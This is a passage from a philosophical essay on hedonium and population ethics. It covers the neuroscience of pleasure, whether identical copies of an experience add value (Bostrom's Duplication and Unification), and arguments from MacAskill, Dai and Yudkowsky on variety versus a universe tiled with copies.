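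Armstrong thinks symbols get their meaning from matching things in the world. If a program has a concept, an observer should be able to identify it from how the program uses it, even if someone has relabelled everything. Suppose the happiest experience involves building on a happy memory. The program would then have to form, retrieve and use memories each time the experience occurs. Attaching the word "memory" to a file the program never opens would not be enough, because any other word could replace it without changing what the program does.

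Expectation is harder to include, since a being that expects things must sometimes be right and sometimes be surprised. A program that runs the same moment again and again is either always right or always wrong. A mind that cares about being able to explore has a similar problem, because the space around it is full of other tiles. Designers who solved these problems might end up with a vast number of varied agents who interact, learn and happen to be extremely happy. Armstrong says he probably wouldn't object to that, but he isn't sure it should be called hedonium.

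One reader commented that Armstrong was explaining what it takes to be intelligent or to mean something, which may differ from what it takes to feel happy. The reader argued that even if some complexity is necessary, this only limits how densely pleasure can fill the universe, and that an animal-level mind might be just as happy as a human one. Armstrong answered that either hedonium must be more complex than people expect, or happiness doesn't require a sophisticated agent.

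Another reader suggested filling the universe with human brains that receive constant artificial pleasure. The reader thought that those brains would presumably feel something, and that it would be odd if a computer version needed a much richer life than they had. Armstrong asked in what sense they would still be human if they never used their memories. That is a fair question about whether they would be people, but it doesn't settle whether they would feel pleasure.

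Swapping the words is a good argument against the crude program, but it doesn't show that pleasure needs a connection with the outside world. A child who grew up calling pain "pleasure" would still be hurt by a burn, and on Moen's theory the hurt is part of the experience whatever anyone calls it. The examples of memory and expectation apply only to kinds of happiness that involve them. In *Sustained Experience of Emotion After Loss of Memory in Patients With Amnesia* (2010), Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed happy and sad films to people with severe damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The patients' feelings outlasted their memory of the films. They still had language and older memories, and so far more of a mind than a minimal tile would have, but their happiness evidently didn't depend on remembering what had caused it.

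### Liking and wanting in the brain

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies pleasure in rats by putting drops of liquid in their mouths and filming their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, and human babies react much the same way. Berridge calls the process behind the positive reactions "liking", with quotation marks because it may or may not involve conscious pleasure. He distinguishes it from "wanting", the motivation to get a reward.

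Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward?*, described rats in which a toxin had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions most involved in motivation. The rats would not eat and would have starved without tube feeding, but their faces reacted normally to sugar. Conversely, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991), in *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?*, stimulated rats' brains with an electric current, which made them eat much more but produced no additional signs of liking the food.

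These results suggest that a tile could leave out much of the machinery that makes animals pursue things. They don't refute Heathwood's definition, because the desire it requires is for a sensation the subject already has. A rat that won't cross its cage for sugar may still desire the taste while the sugar is in its mouth.

The brain sites that amplify liking are small. Susana Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, injected an opioid drug at different points in a region near the front of rats' brains. Injections at many of these points made the rats eat more, but only those within about one cubic millimetre also increased their positive reactions to sugar. A rat's brain is roughly 2,000 cubic millimetres, so if this hotspot could produce pleasure by itself, most of the brain would be unnecessary for it.

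The drug in the experiment increased a reaction to sugar that the rest of the nervous system was already producing, so the experiment doesn't show that pleasure can exist without the rest of a mind. The hotspot may work like a radio's volume control, which makes no sound on its own. This fits Moen's theory quite well, and it is a reason not to assume that a universe full of copied hotspots would contain any pleasure.

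Positive reactions to sweetness can occur without a working cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In *The Gustofacial Response*, Jacob Steiner (1973) found that infants born without most of the forebrain made much the same faces as other newborns when given sweet, sour and bitter liquids. In *The Taste Reactivity Test*, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren (1978) disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem in rats and found that the rats still responded positively to sugar and gaped at quinine.

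Either a brainstem can feel pleasure or these facial reactions can occur without any feeling, and we can't tell which from the experiments. *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior and Judgments of Value* (2005), by Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The researchers flashed pictures of happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to notice. Thirsty participants drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, although they reported no change in how they felt. If something like liking can influence a healthy adult unconsciously, a facial reaction in someone with a damaged brain is not good evidence that they feel pleasure.

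People who can describe their feelings provide better evidence. Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel studied a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain (*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience After Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, 2013). Many researchers connect the insula, a part of the cortex, with feeling, but the man still reported pleasure and pain. So pleasure doesn't need the insula, though it may need other parts of the cortex, and he had plenty of those left.

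### Pleasure in digital systems

Most proposals for hedonium involve computers, which makes the evidence from animals harder to apply. In 2025 and 2026, researchers had no accepted test for pleasure in a digital system and disagreed about whether such pleasure was possible. Moen's theory requires an experience and Heathwood's requires a sensation, but neither explains whether a computer could have either.

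Some theories of consciousness imply that ordinary computers can't feel pleasure. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, quoted in Taylor's review, argue that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even if they faithfully simulated a human brain. On their view, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so hedonium might need special hardware. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, each tile of hedonium would also need energy to keep its tissue alive.

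Experiments on language models haven't settled the matter. In *Can LLMs Make Trade-Offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. The instructions stated that some choices would bring the model pain or pleasure of a given intensity. Several models gave up points once the stated intensity was high enough. But the pleasure existed only as a statement in the instructions, which makes the experiment very similar to Armstrong's program with a happiness label. The models had learned from human writing how people trade pleasure against other things, and could have imitated that behavior without feeling anything.

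Anthropic (2025) reported in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* that when two copies of Claude talked freely to each other, they often drifted into expressing gratitude and spiritual bliss. The models may have learned this language from human writing, which contains a great deal of it, although the conversations resemble hedonium on a small scale. Anthropic remained uncertain whether its models had any experiences.

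Better evidence could raise or lower the estimated size of the tile. The estimate would fall if people with extensive brain damage kept reporting intense pleasure after losing most of their ability to plan, remember and imagine. It would rise if stimulating a hotspot felt good only when wide areas of the cortex were also active, or if the greatest pleasures turned out to depend on understanding what they were about. For digital hedonium, the most useful finding might come from medicine. If surgeons replaced a patient's damaged pleasure circuits with a chip and the patient said that food tasted as good as ever, that would show that a chip can do at least part of what those circuits do. But the chip would still be connected to the rest of a human brain, and a tile containing only the chip couldn't report whether it felt good.

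## Whether an identical copy adds value

Filling the universe with copies of a blissful device makes sense only if the billionth copy adds something that the first didn't already provide. But if a billion devices run exactly the same process and feel the same thing, they may have a single experience running in a billion places rather than a billion experiences.

The number of experiences is a separate question from how much each additional one is worth. Someone could believe that a billion identical devices have a billion experiences, most of which add very little value, or that every experience is worth the same but the devices have only one between them.

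### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two atom-for-atom identical brains in the same conscious state. Duplication is the view that the brains produce two experiences. Unification is the view that they produce only one, which either brain alone would have produced. Neither view settles how many people there are, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one.

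Suppose each of *N* identical devices would have an experience worth *u* if it were the only one. If the values of separate experiences add up, the devices are worth *N* × *u* in total under Duplication, but only *u* under Unification. With a billion devices and *u* = 5, the total is 5 billion under Duplication and 5 under Unification. A maximizer that accepted Unification would build a second copy only as a backup.

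Living brains probably never match exactly, so hedonium made of tissue might avoid the problem. Digital hedonium wouldn't, because two reliable computers that run the same program from the same starting point, in identical virtual surroundings, go through exactly the same steps.

### Bostrom's case for Duplication

On Unification, copying a brain in agony adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Torturing a person would also add no pain if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that a distant duplicate could make torture any less wrong.

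Bostrom thought the cosmological data of the time suggested that the universe is probably infinite, with infinitely many planets. Random processes have some chance, however small, of producing any given state of a human brain, so in an infinite universe every possible state occurs somewhere with probability one, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true, a duplicate brain state would add no new experience, so nobody could ever cause a new pain or a new pleasure. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can, so he rejects Unification. Random processes could presumably produce any small blissful device too, so a supporter of hedonium who accepted Unification would have no reason to build even the first one.

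A contributor who signed as Bruno called this argument "wishful thinking" in a 2008 mailing list reply. The objection has some merit, because Bostrom reasons from what ethics seems to require to a conclusion about how many experiences exist. Bruno proposed instead that all experiences occur but some histories are rarer than others, and that this is enough to preserve ethics. However, if making another copy of a happy history makes it less rare, then copies do matter, and Bruno's view is close to Duplication in practice.

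An infinite universe is also a problem for Duplication, since adding one pain to infinitely many leaves the total unchanged. Li and Saad (2023), in *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, describe the resulting paralysis, in which peace on Earth would make an infinitely valuable world no better than genocide would. They note that philosophers have proposed ways to rank infinite worlds without comparing totals. On Duplication, these methods could still count torture as making the world worse, because it creates a pain that would not otherwise exist. On Unification, torture adds no pain if an identical one already exists elsewhere, as it would in such a universe.

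Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers have faulty instruments or hallucinate, and read 3.1 instead. On Duplication, correct readings vastly outnumber the others, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is 2.7. On Unification, each fully specific experience exists only once, so there are presumably as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature. Even if there were more possible experiences of reading 2.7, their number wouldn't depend on the temperature, so the reading would still not be evidence of it. Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might explain evidence in some other way, but expects the explanation to be less natural.

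Another of his examples is less persuasive. He imagines a brain that starts to produce experience at 10:32 pm, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stops at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred. A defender of Unification can answer that the person feels everything throughout, but that their feelings after 10:34 are ones the universe already contained. This answer fits common sense about one's own mind but not about ethics, because pricking the person's finger at 10:35 might still add no pain to the universe.

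The only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of these brains, no single swap would move you across the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each lump of matter has its own experience at every stage, so there are always two experiences, whether we say that the brains have changed places or only exchanged their matter.

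### When one mind becomes two

If two brains have two experiences, the second must appear at some stage of the copying. To find out when, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines splitting one lengthwise. He first imagines a plane running down the middle of every copper wire and component, and supposes that no current happens to cross it. Then he slides a thin sheet of insulation along the plane. Finally, he moves the two halves far apart.

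Drawing an imaginary plane has no effect, and moving halves that already work independently changes only their location. The second experience must therefore appear when the insulation goes in, even though no current changes course at that moment. But if something blocked part of one half, the insulation would now stop current from flowing around the obstacle through the other half. The halves could therefore perform different computations if they received different inputs.

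Oddly, this means that making a hedonium device's wires thicker adds no pleasure, but dividing the device with a sheet of insulation could double it. Bostrom gives each half the same current as the original device, but he also says that signal strength plays no part in the computation. If each half could work on half the original current, the same power would produce twice the pleasure, so efficient hedonium would have the thinnest wires that still worked.

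The insulation could also go in one component at a time. Doubling a single logic gate adds no experience, because a gate's operation is far too simple to feel like anything. But once the doubled circuitry is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to have an experience on its own, part of the original experience occurs twice. If this happened during 3 seconds of a steady 10-second bliss, there would be 13 seconds of bliss in total.

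An extremely thin insulating sheet could instead go in everywhere at once and slowly thicken. Bostrom treats a poor insulator as a set of random switches, each with some probability of letting a signal across. If the switches operate constantly but happen to block every signal during one run, the halves behave like two computers, though only by accident. Bostrom thinks that running a program requires a certain reliability, which comes in degrees. The doubling might therefore come in degrees too, giving, for example, 1.78 experiences of exactly the same kind.

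A single computer can raise the same problem. Suppose each of its gates has a 0.99 probability of giving the right output, and during one run they all happen to do so every time. By making the gates less and less reliable, we could gradually go from a computer running a program to a series of random events that merely resembles one. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience produced by the program would vanish at some exact level of reliability, and suggests that there could be 0.85 of an experience. It would feel no fainter than a whole one. There would be less of it only in the way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache. One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the program ran, but Bostrom thinks fractions would describe such cases more precisely.

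If he is right, the value of a set of devices is *u* times a quantity that needn't be a whole number. This would rarely matter for unreliable computers, because they are so unlikely to complete a long computation correctly by luck. With gates that are right 99 percent of the time, 1,000 operations all come out right about once in 23,000 runs, and a mind needs far more than 1,000 operations.

Fractional quantities of experience matter more for the evidence about whether chips can feel. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that experience would survive if silicon chips that did the same job gradually replaced a person's neurons. Otherwise, bright red might fade to a murky pink without the person noticing, which is hard to believe. Bostrom points out that the quantity of experience could shrink while its quality stayed the same, so the person would have nothing to notice. The patient with a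 chip in place of damaged pleasure circuits could therefore sincerely report no change and still have less pleasure than before.

### A billion shades of the same bliss

Forethought's MacAskill considered using Unification, on which exact copies are worthless, as a basis for the value of variety, but he was dissatisfied with the future that would be best on this view. A maximizer would begin with the experience that yields the most value per unit of resources. A version with a background object in a slightly different shade would count as a new experience, worth essentially as much as the first. The maximizer would therefore make a vast number of experiences that differ only in trivial details.

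It wouldn't need many details. Suppose the background contains *k* spots, each light or dark, and the mind sees all of them. There are then 2ᵏ possible backgrounds. Using 127 spots would be enough to give a different background to each of the 10³⁸ minds that the Virgo Supercluster could run at once. Unification also applies across time, so a device that replayed the same second would add nothing after the first time. But 182 spots would be enough to give every mind a new background every second for a billion years.

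Any loss of efficiency from changing the spots would probably be tiny. If pattern A yields 5 units of value per unit of energy, its altered versions yield 4.999, and pattern B yields 4.99, the maximizer would make every version of A before making any copies of B.

Under Unification, the maximizer could still need a larger tile. A device that feels only bliss and one faint colour has at most one version for each colour it can distinguish. If it can distinguish a million colours, a million devices would cover every version, and the maximizer would need a richer design. A richer mind would have more details to vary, but the variations wouldn't have to be interesting.

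All this depends on what makes two experiences different. If a difference in the computation is enough, even one that nobody feels, a unique serial number in each device's memory might make their experiences distinct. If identical parts of experiences merge, not just identical whole experiences, all the devices might share a single instance of pleasure, and changing the spots would add new backgrounds but no new pleasure. Such merging is hard to reconcile with Moen's theory that pleasure can't be separated from the rest of an experience.

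### *Answer to Job*

The blogger Scott Alexander used the same reasoning to explain evil in his short story *Answer to Job* (2015). Job asks why God didn't create a perfectly just and happy universe. God says that He did, but that He couldn't create a second, identical one, because on a computational theory of identity, two people whose experience is entirely bliss are one person. Job suggests changing one detail, such as making the sun a cube. God says He has already made every possible variation. When He ran out of perfect universes, He made ones with a little evil, and eventually ones with a great deal, so that every possible being with more happiness than suffering would exist.

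MacAskill reads the story as a combination of Unification and something like the total view. Strictly, the story concerns identical people, while Bostrom's question concerns identical experiences, but the effect on the total is the same. God creates great variety only because His resources are unlimited, so His choice is between creating Job and not creating him. A civilization with limited energy would have to give up something else to make Job, and a perfect universe with a cubic sun would be a better use of that energy. The civilization would run out of energy long before it reached the universes that contain evil.

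Li and Saad discuss a similar academic view, on which God creates every universe worth creating because each addition makes the world better. They object that a large enough collection of universes only slightly better than ours would then be better than a collection of the best possible ones. Alexander's version seems open to a similar objection, because unification removes only duplicates from the sum, and enormous numbers of mediocre lives can still outweigh excellent ones if they all differ slightly.

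MacAskill's own preference for variety is a moral claim and doesn't depend on how many experiences identical brains have. He thinks that two identical blissful lives are much better than one. On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a copy with one shade changed both add almost as much as the original, and both add less as similar lives accumulate. The possible combinations give different values for *N* devices:

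| Number of experiences | Worth of each further similar experience | *N* exact copies | *N* versions in slightly different shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The same | *N* × *u* | *N* × *u* |
| Unification | The same | *u* | *N* × *u* |
| Duplication | Less and less | Between *u* and *N* × *u* | About the same as exact copies |
| Unification | Less and less | *u* | Between *u* and *N* × *u* |

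Someone who wants real variety, and not just slight differences, therefore can't rely on unification and needs the moral claim that each additional similar experience is worth less than the last.

### A hundred identical universes

*Population ethics and the value of variety*, an essay on LessWrong, says it is hard to care much more about 100 identical copies of our universe, running in parallel, than about one, but that 100 equally good universes that differed in interesting ways would sound far more appealing. Similarly, it says that ten equally happy people seem more valuable if they are all different than if they are exactly alike.

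Unification implies that the common reaction to 100 identical universes, that they are no better than one, is correct, because the other 99 add no experiences. But it doesn't explain the reaction very well. Suppose the universes were identical except that one person's front door was a different shade in each. Under Unification, that person's experiences of the door would now count separately in each universe, along with any other experiences the change affected. Someone who was unmoved by 100 identical universes would hardly care more about them because of this difference. Unification also implies that 100 identical universes full of torture contain no more suffering than one, which fewer people will find natural.

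A supporter of Duplication who thinks value adds up has to say that 100 universes are 100 times as good, and that the reaction is a mistake. A plausible explanation for the mistake is that someone who pictures one universe has already pictured everything that happens in the others, so the number 100 adds nothing to the picture. People have similar trouble with large numbers in general, and find it hard to care a thousand times as much about a thousand strangers as about one. A person can also accept Duplication and keep the reaction, by holding that there are 100 sets of experiences but the later ones are worth less.

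One reader of the essay imagined a choice between rescuing 11 people who are all alike and 10 who are all different, and noted that the 11 would argue for their own rescue because there is one more of them. This is a good reason to doubt that likeness makes people matter less, but it doesn't test Unification. Eleven people in different seats of a lifeboat see different things, so they have 11 experiences on either view. Another reader thought that 11 copies who never diverged would be more like one person with especially intense experiences. On Bostrom's account, extra copies increase the quantity of an experience without making it feel more intense, so that comparison is misleading.

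The essay also distinguishes goods that keep their value when repeated from goods that don't. Eating the same flavour of ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. But a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and then wrote the same song again would have suffered something horrible. Our universe contains both kinds of good, and the bliss of a simple device is much more like the ice cream. Someone could therefore care little about 100 copies of our universe, because the copies would only repeat its songs and discoveries, and still think 100 identical blissful devices were 100 times as good as one.

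## Whether supporters and critics both assume that value adds up

Someone who rejects hedonium because it leaves out friendship, knowledge and art may still be committed to filling the universe with copies of something. Suppose this critic divides the reachable universe into *n* places with equal resources and judges the whole by

*V* = *g*(*x*₁) + *g*(*x*₂) + … + *g*(*x*ₙ),

where *x*₁ is everything that happens in place 1, and *g* gives the value of a place considered on its own. A hedonist's *g* counts only pleasure, while the critic's *g* can be as complicated as human values are. But if one arrangement scores higher on *g* than any other, the best universe has that arrangement in every place, just as the hedonist's has the most efficient device in every place. The critic has changed *g* and kept the plus signs. The suspicion is that many critics of hedonium object only to the choice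 of tile.

### How the tile grows

If only pleasure counts, the best pattern to copy is the smallest device that can feel it efficiently. A critic might reply that pleasure is worth much more as part of a life with memories and successful plans, in which case the pattern is a whole life. If friendship also counts, the pattern must include at least two people. Science and art need teachers, audiences and traditions, so if they count, the pattern may have to be a city. A critic who also values wilderness, rival cultures and a long history may need to copy an improved version of the Earth.

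Each good added to the tile makes it larger and more varied inside, so fewer copies fit. By Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, the Virgo Supercluster could hold ten trillion copies of an Earth with ten billion inhabitants. Every novel written on one of these Earths would also be written on all the others, and each author would believe that nobody else had written it.

A reader who replied to Forethought's MacAskill defended a universe of this kind and suggested that someone's welfare may depend on what happens around them as well as on their internal states. On some theories, relationships are intrinsically good for people, and a relationship with your own clone might be worth less than one with somebody different. Copying the happiest person would then fail to copy their happiness, and the smallest unit to copy would be a community.

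Suppose a person has welfare 5 alone and gains 1 for each companion unlike themselves, up to a maximum of four. Five different people living together then have welfare 9 each. With resources for 100 people, 100 copies of one person have a total welfare of 500, while 20 copies of the group of five have a total of 900. Adding a sixth kind of person to the group would not raise anyone's welfare further, so the repeated group needs no more than five people.

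Under the reader's suggestion, a person's surroundings affect how well off they are, but a given level of welfare counts the same wherever it occurs, so separability still holds. The reader accepts that a maximizer could still fill the universe with copies of a large enough unit, and thinks that repeatedly copying an upgraded Earth is "not obviously worse than a more pluralistic world".

This is a good answer to the complaint that hedonium's inhabitants would be alone. People on the copied Earths would have real friends and could meet as many kinds of people as they wanted. Anyone who still objects has to claim that variety matters even when nobody experiences a lack of it.

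### Complex values and simple futures

The AI Alignment Forum's claim that complex values have no homogeneous optimum is true inside an Earth-sized tile, but not across trillions of copies of it. Wei Dai's 2010 LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* makes a related point by imagining an alien with every human value, plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as that wish is impossible to fulfil, the alien is hard to distinguish from a human. But if it passes its values on to a superintelligent machine, the future will be very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

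Dai thought that humans might resemble the alien more than they realize. People want many things, but someone with the resources of a galaxy might easily satisfy most of those desires. Suppose an agent values ten goods at 1 per unit of resources, up to 100 units each, and values pleasure at only 0.01 per unit, but without limit. With 1,000 units of resources, the agent uses them all on the ten goods. With a million, it still uses 1,000 on the goods, but puts the other 999,000 into pleasure. The universe would then be 99.9 percent hedonium because of a value that didn't affect the agent's behavior when resources were scarce.

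Dai didn't claim to know which human values keep growing with resources, and noted that the resulting future needn't be simple. He also pointed out that his argument assumes values add together. If one value multiplies another, leaving out the first could be a serious mistake even if it needs few resources.

The best universe depends on whether goods multiply each other's value within each place or across the whole universe. If pleasure is worth something only in places where people also have friends, every tile must include friends. If instead the existence of true friendship anywhere multiplies the value of the whole universe by ten, a maximizer would create a single pair of friends and fill the rest of the universe with hedonium. On this second theory, value doesn't add up across places, yet the best universe is almost perfectly uniform. Non-additive value is therefore not enough to guarantee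 variety on the largest scale. Another copy of a tile must also be worth less than a somewhat inferior tile of a new kind, however large the tiles are.

### Boredom in one mind and in many

In Yudkowsky's boredom example, the best-known objection to repetition, a mind replays one experience until the end of time and throughout all the space it can reach. The example combines repetition over time with repetition across space, but the two can occur separately. In a hypothetical universe of duplicate lives, a billion people each make a long series of discoveries, but all the lives are exactly alike. In a hypothetical universe of frozen moments, a billion people each replay one moment forever, but no two people have the same moment.

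Most of what Yudkowsky writes about boredom counts against the frozen moments. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he suggests that an activity is boring when it "isn't teaching you insights you didn't already know". His example is playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time, which would be just as repetitive with slightly different colours. He wants a "steady trickle of mid-level novelty". Breathing can repeat forever because it is so basic, and reasoning because it is so general, but the activities in between should keep changing.

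Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) concerns problems that are fun "to a given brain". Solving one problem makes others that teach the same lesson less fun. But one person learning a lesson doesn't stop an identical person in another galaxy from learning it for the first time, so by this standard nothing in a universe of duplicate lives is boring.

Some of his other examples involve many minds. He imagines a species without a human sense of boredom, in which "every alien throughout their civilization" plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game over and over. An older wiki entry on LessWrong likewise describes "a future full of individuals replaying only one optimal experience". In both cases, each individual's life is also repetitive, so we can't tell whether the similarity between individuals makes things worse.

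Yudkowsky comes closer to comparing whole lives when he imagines aliens who get bored more easily than humans. They might look at one day in the life of one human and never bother with the rest of us. But he presents this as an alien taste, and says their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us.

His clearest statement about similarity between people is in a list of rights that he dated to around 2005 or earlier and quoted in the comments on Dai's post. The list includes the right "to be noticeably unique within a local world". If each Earth counted as a separate local world, an improved Earth could respect this right for all its inhabitants even if it were one of ten trillion copies.

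Yudkowsky also discussed distant duplicates in *For The People Who Are Still Alive* (2008), citing the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that, in an infinite universe, an exact duplicate of you should exist within about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] For The People Who Are Still Alive*, it makes more sense to care whether the people we can influence are happy than whether particular people exist nearby, since they exist somewhere anyway. This departs from the total view, on which a new happy life adds the same value no matter who exists elsewhere. But it gives no reason to want variety nearby, because if every kind of person already exists somewhere, we might as well create only the happiest kind.

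A principle called Live Every Life Once would extend the boredom argument to duplicate lives. A reader of *Population ethics and the value of variety* explained that a planner who follows it judges an outcome as if one person were going to live every life in it, one after another. If that person would rather read different books at different times, it is better for Alice and Bob to read different books. The principle ranks outcomes as the total view does only if the value of living two lives in sequence is the sum of their separate values.

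But the principle can also favour sameness. If a person would prefer to keep one religion throughout life, the principle implies that it is better for Alice and Bob to share a religion. Someone who lived duplicate lives in sequence, without remembering the earlier ones, would learn each lesson afresh. Those lives would pass Yudkowsky's test of boredom, so the argument works only if variety is good even when nobody could notice its absence.

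### What the other critics deny

Someone convinced by Nozick's experience machine that people need contact with reality could still favor filling the universe with copies of one person who really does write a great novel. Crisp's oyster example casts doubt on adding up mild pleasures within a life but not on adding up lives, so someone who accepts it could still favor a monoculture of a trillion Haydns who each write the same symphonies.

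*Population ethics and the value of variety* differs by directly questioning the value of copies. Even so, it treats simple pleasures, such as eating ice cream, as goods that add up, and only creative and other unrepeatable goods as needing variety. Dai's point about resources then becomes a problem. If a civilization eventually ran short of songs worth writing, but each further ice cream was as good as the last, most of the universe's resources might go to providing the pleasure of eating ice cream.

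The critics therefore differ in what they would have to give up to avoid a tiled universe:

| Critic | What the critic denies | Whether the best universe could still be tiled |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | That only experiences matter | Yes, with people in contact with reality |
| Crisp | That enough mild pleasure could outdo Haydn's life | Yes, with lives like Haydn's |
| Yudkowsky | That a mind should replay its best experience | Yes, if each tile is a varied world |
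| The reader who replied to MacAskill | That welfare depends only on internal states | Yes, with communities or Earths |
| *Population ethics and the value of variety* | That copies of unrepeatable goods add up | Only so far as simple pleasures take over |
| MacAskill | That a life counts the same however many are like it | No |

"Yes" in this table means that the stated objection leaves tiling possible, though the critic might have other reasons to dislike it. For example, Bostrom's warning about losing mental faculties suggests only that the repeated pattern should be richer, but in estimating what we lose by leaving the stars unused, he also allows that diversity may be part of what is good.

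### Why theories that don't add also favour uniformity

Dropping addition doesn't by itself avoid a monoculture. In his draft for Forethought, MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, but people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, talents and accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply the opposite:

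- **Pareto:** Suppose the same value-bearers exist in two worlds. If some are better off in one of them and none are worse off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** Only the number of value-bearers at each welfare level matters, so two worlds that match in this respect are equally good.

To illustrate the proof, suppose Variety contains three people: a monk with welfare 8, a sailor with welfare 9 and a composer with welfare 10.

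1. Raise the monk and the sailor to 10, but let them go on being a monk and a sailor. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto the new world is better than Variety.
2. Replace the monk and the sailor with copies of the composer, also at 10. This world is Homogeneity. The welfare levels are still 10, 10 and 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the world in step 1.
3. A world exactly as good as one that is better than Variety must itself be better than Variety. Therefore, Homogeneity is better than Variety.

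The proof doesn't require adding welfare levels. Homogeneity is also better on the average view, which isn't additive, and on a critical-level view, which adds up only the amount by which each life's welfare exceeds some fixed level, such as 2. Egalitarians have an extra reason to prefer Homogeneity, because it removes all inequality.

| Measure | Variety (8, 9, 10) | Homogeneity (10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
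| Total welfare | 27 | 30 |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | 21 | 24 |
| Average welfare | 9 | 10 |
| Gap between best and worst off | 2 | 0 |

If welfare depends on living among people unlike oneself, three copies of the composer might not all reach 10, and Homogeneity might be impossible. The proof would still hold, because it shows only that Homogeneity would be better if it existed. The same reasoning applies to whole communities, if each has a level of value and the two principles hold for them. A maximizer could then raise every community to the level of the best one and replace them all with copies of it.

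According to MacAskill, almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept both principles. These theories share an assumption called formal welfarism, which is that welfare levels contain all the information needed to compare worlds. Welfare levels of 10, 10 and 10 could describe a monk, a sailor and a composer or three identical composers, so a theory that uses only those numbers can't rank the varied trio higher. It must either rank Homogeneity above the original Variety or, if it rejects one of the principles, treat the two as incomparable.

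Critics who add up value but count art or wilderness as valuable for their own sake aren't formal welfarists, but they make a similar assumption. They give each place a score that includes its art and wilderness, then judge the whole by the scores alone. Once the scores are fixed, it makes no difference whether the places are alike. Supporters of hedonium share this assumption with many of their critics, and adding the scores is only one way of using them.

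Anyone who values variety for its own sake must reject more than Anonymity. If the monk and the sailor could themselves have lived the composer's life, Pareto alone implies that it would be better if they had. The philosopher Elliott Thornley based an objection to MacAskill on this. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular people worse off and nobody better off. It is hard to see how this could be justified to the monk, who would have been better off as another composer.

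MacAskill replies that anyone who thinks nature, art or knowledge has value apart from welfare must also reject Pareto. If a change made everyone slightly better off but devastated the natural environment, they might well think it made the world worse. He also compares people with moments in a single life. Choosing a varied life over endless repetition of its best moment makes some moments less pleasant than they could have been, but this is not a serious objection to the choice, because the life as a whole is richer.

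The comparison with nature shows that Thornley's principle is more controversial than it looks, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks only welfare matters. The comparison with a single life is weaker, because my less pleasant afternoon is part of a life I have chosen and can enjoy as a whole, whereas the monk and the composer share no such life. MacAskill answers that, from an impartial point of view, the boundaries between people may not matter, and all beings may be like parts of one collective person. This view would answer Thornley, but many people will find it harder to believe than the Pareto principle.

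### What the ancient Egyptians have to do with it

The main argument for separability begins with people whom our choices can't affect. On the average view, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Most people find it absurd that a discovery in a tomb could reverse the couple's decision when it changes nothing about the child and the Egyptians gain nothing either way.

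The same objection applies to aliens in a galaxy we will never visit. If they affected which population we ought to create, we might never have enough information to make the right choice.

In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears criticize one way of excluding the Egyptians, a view defended by the philosopher Kalle Grill that adds up the average welfare of each generation. On this view, the Egyptians don't affect the value of a child born today, because they belong to other generations. But that value still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant, such as those of strangers in the child's own generation.

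As Tarsney and colleagues point out, this view can also rank one outcome above another in which the same people exist and are all better off. Suppose Ann and Ben belong to the same generation and have welfare 10 and 2, for an average of 6. If Ben were instead born a generation later, and they had welfare 9 and 1, the two generations' averages would add up to 10.

According to a result by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, the only separable theories that also satisfy some standard technical conditions are critical-level views, including the total view, whose critical level is 0. Anyone who accepts those conditions but rejects all critical-level views must therefore also reject separability.

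Valuing variety for its own sake conflicts with separability, because a population is varied only if its members differ from one another. Suppose a civilization can build town A, worth 5, or a very different town B, worth 4.9. In an otherwise empty universe, A is the better choice. But if a billion copies of A already exist elsewhere, someone who values variety may prefer B, even though the choice doesn't affect anyone who lives in those copies.

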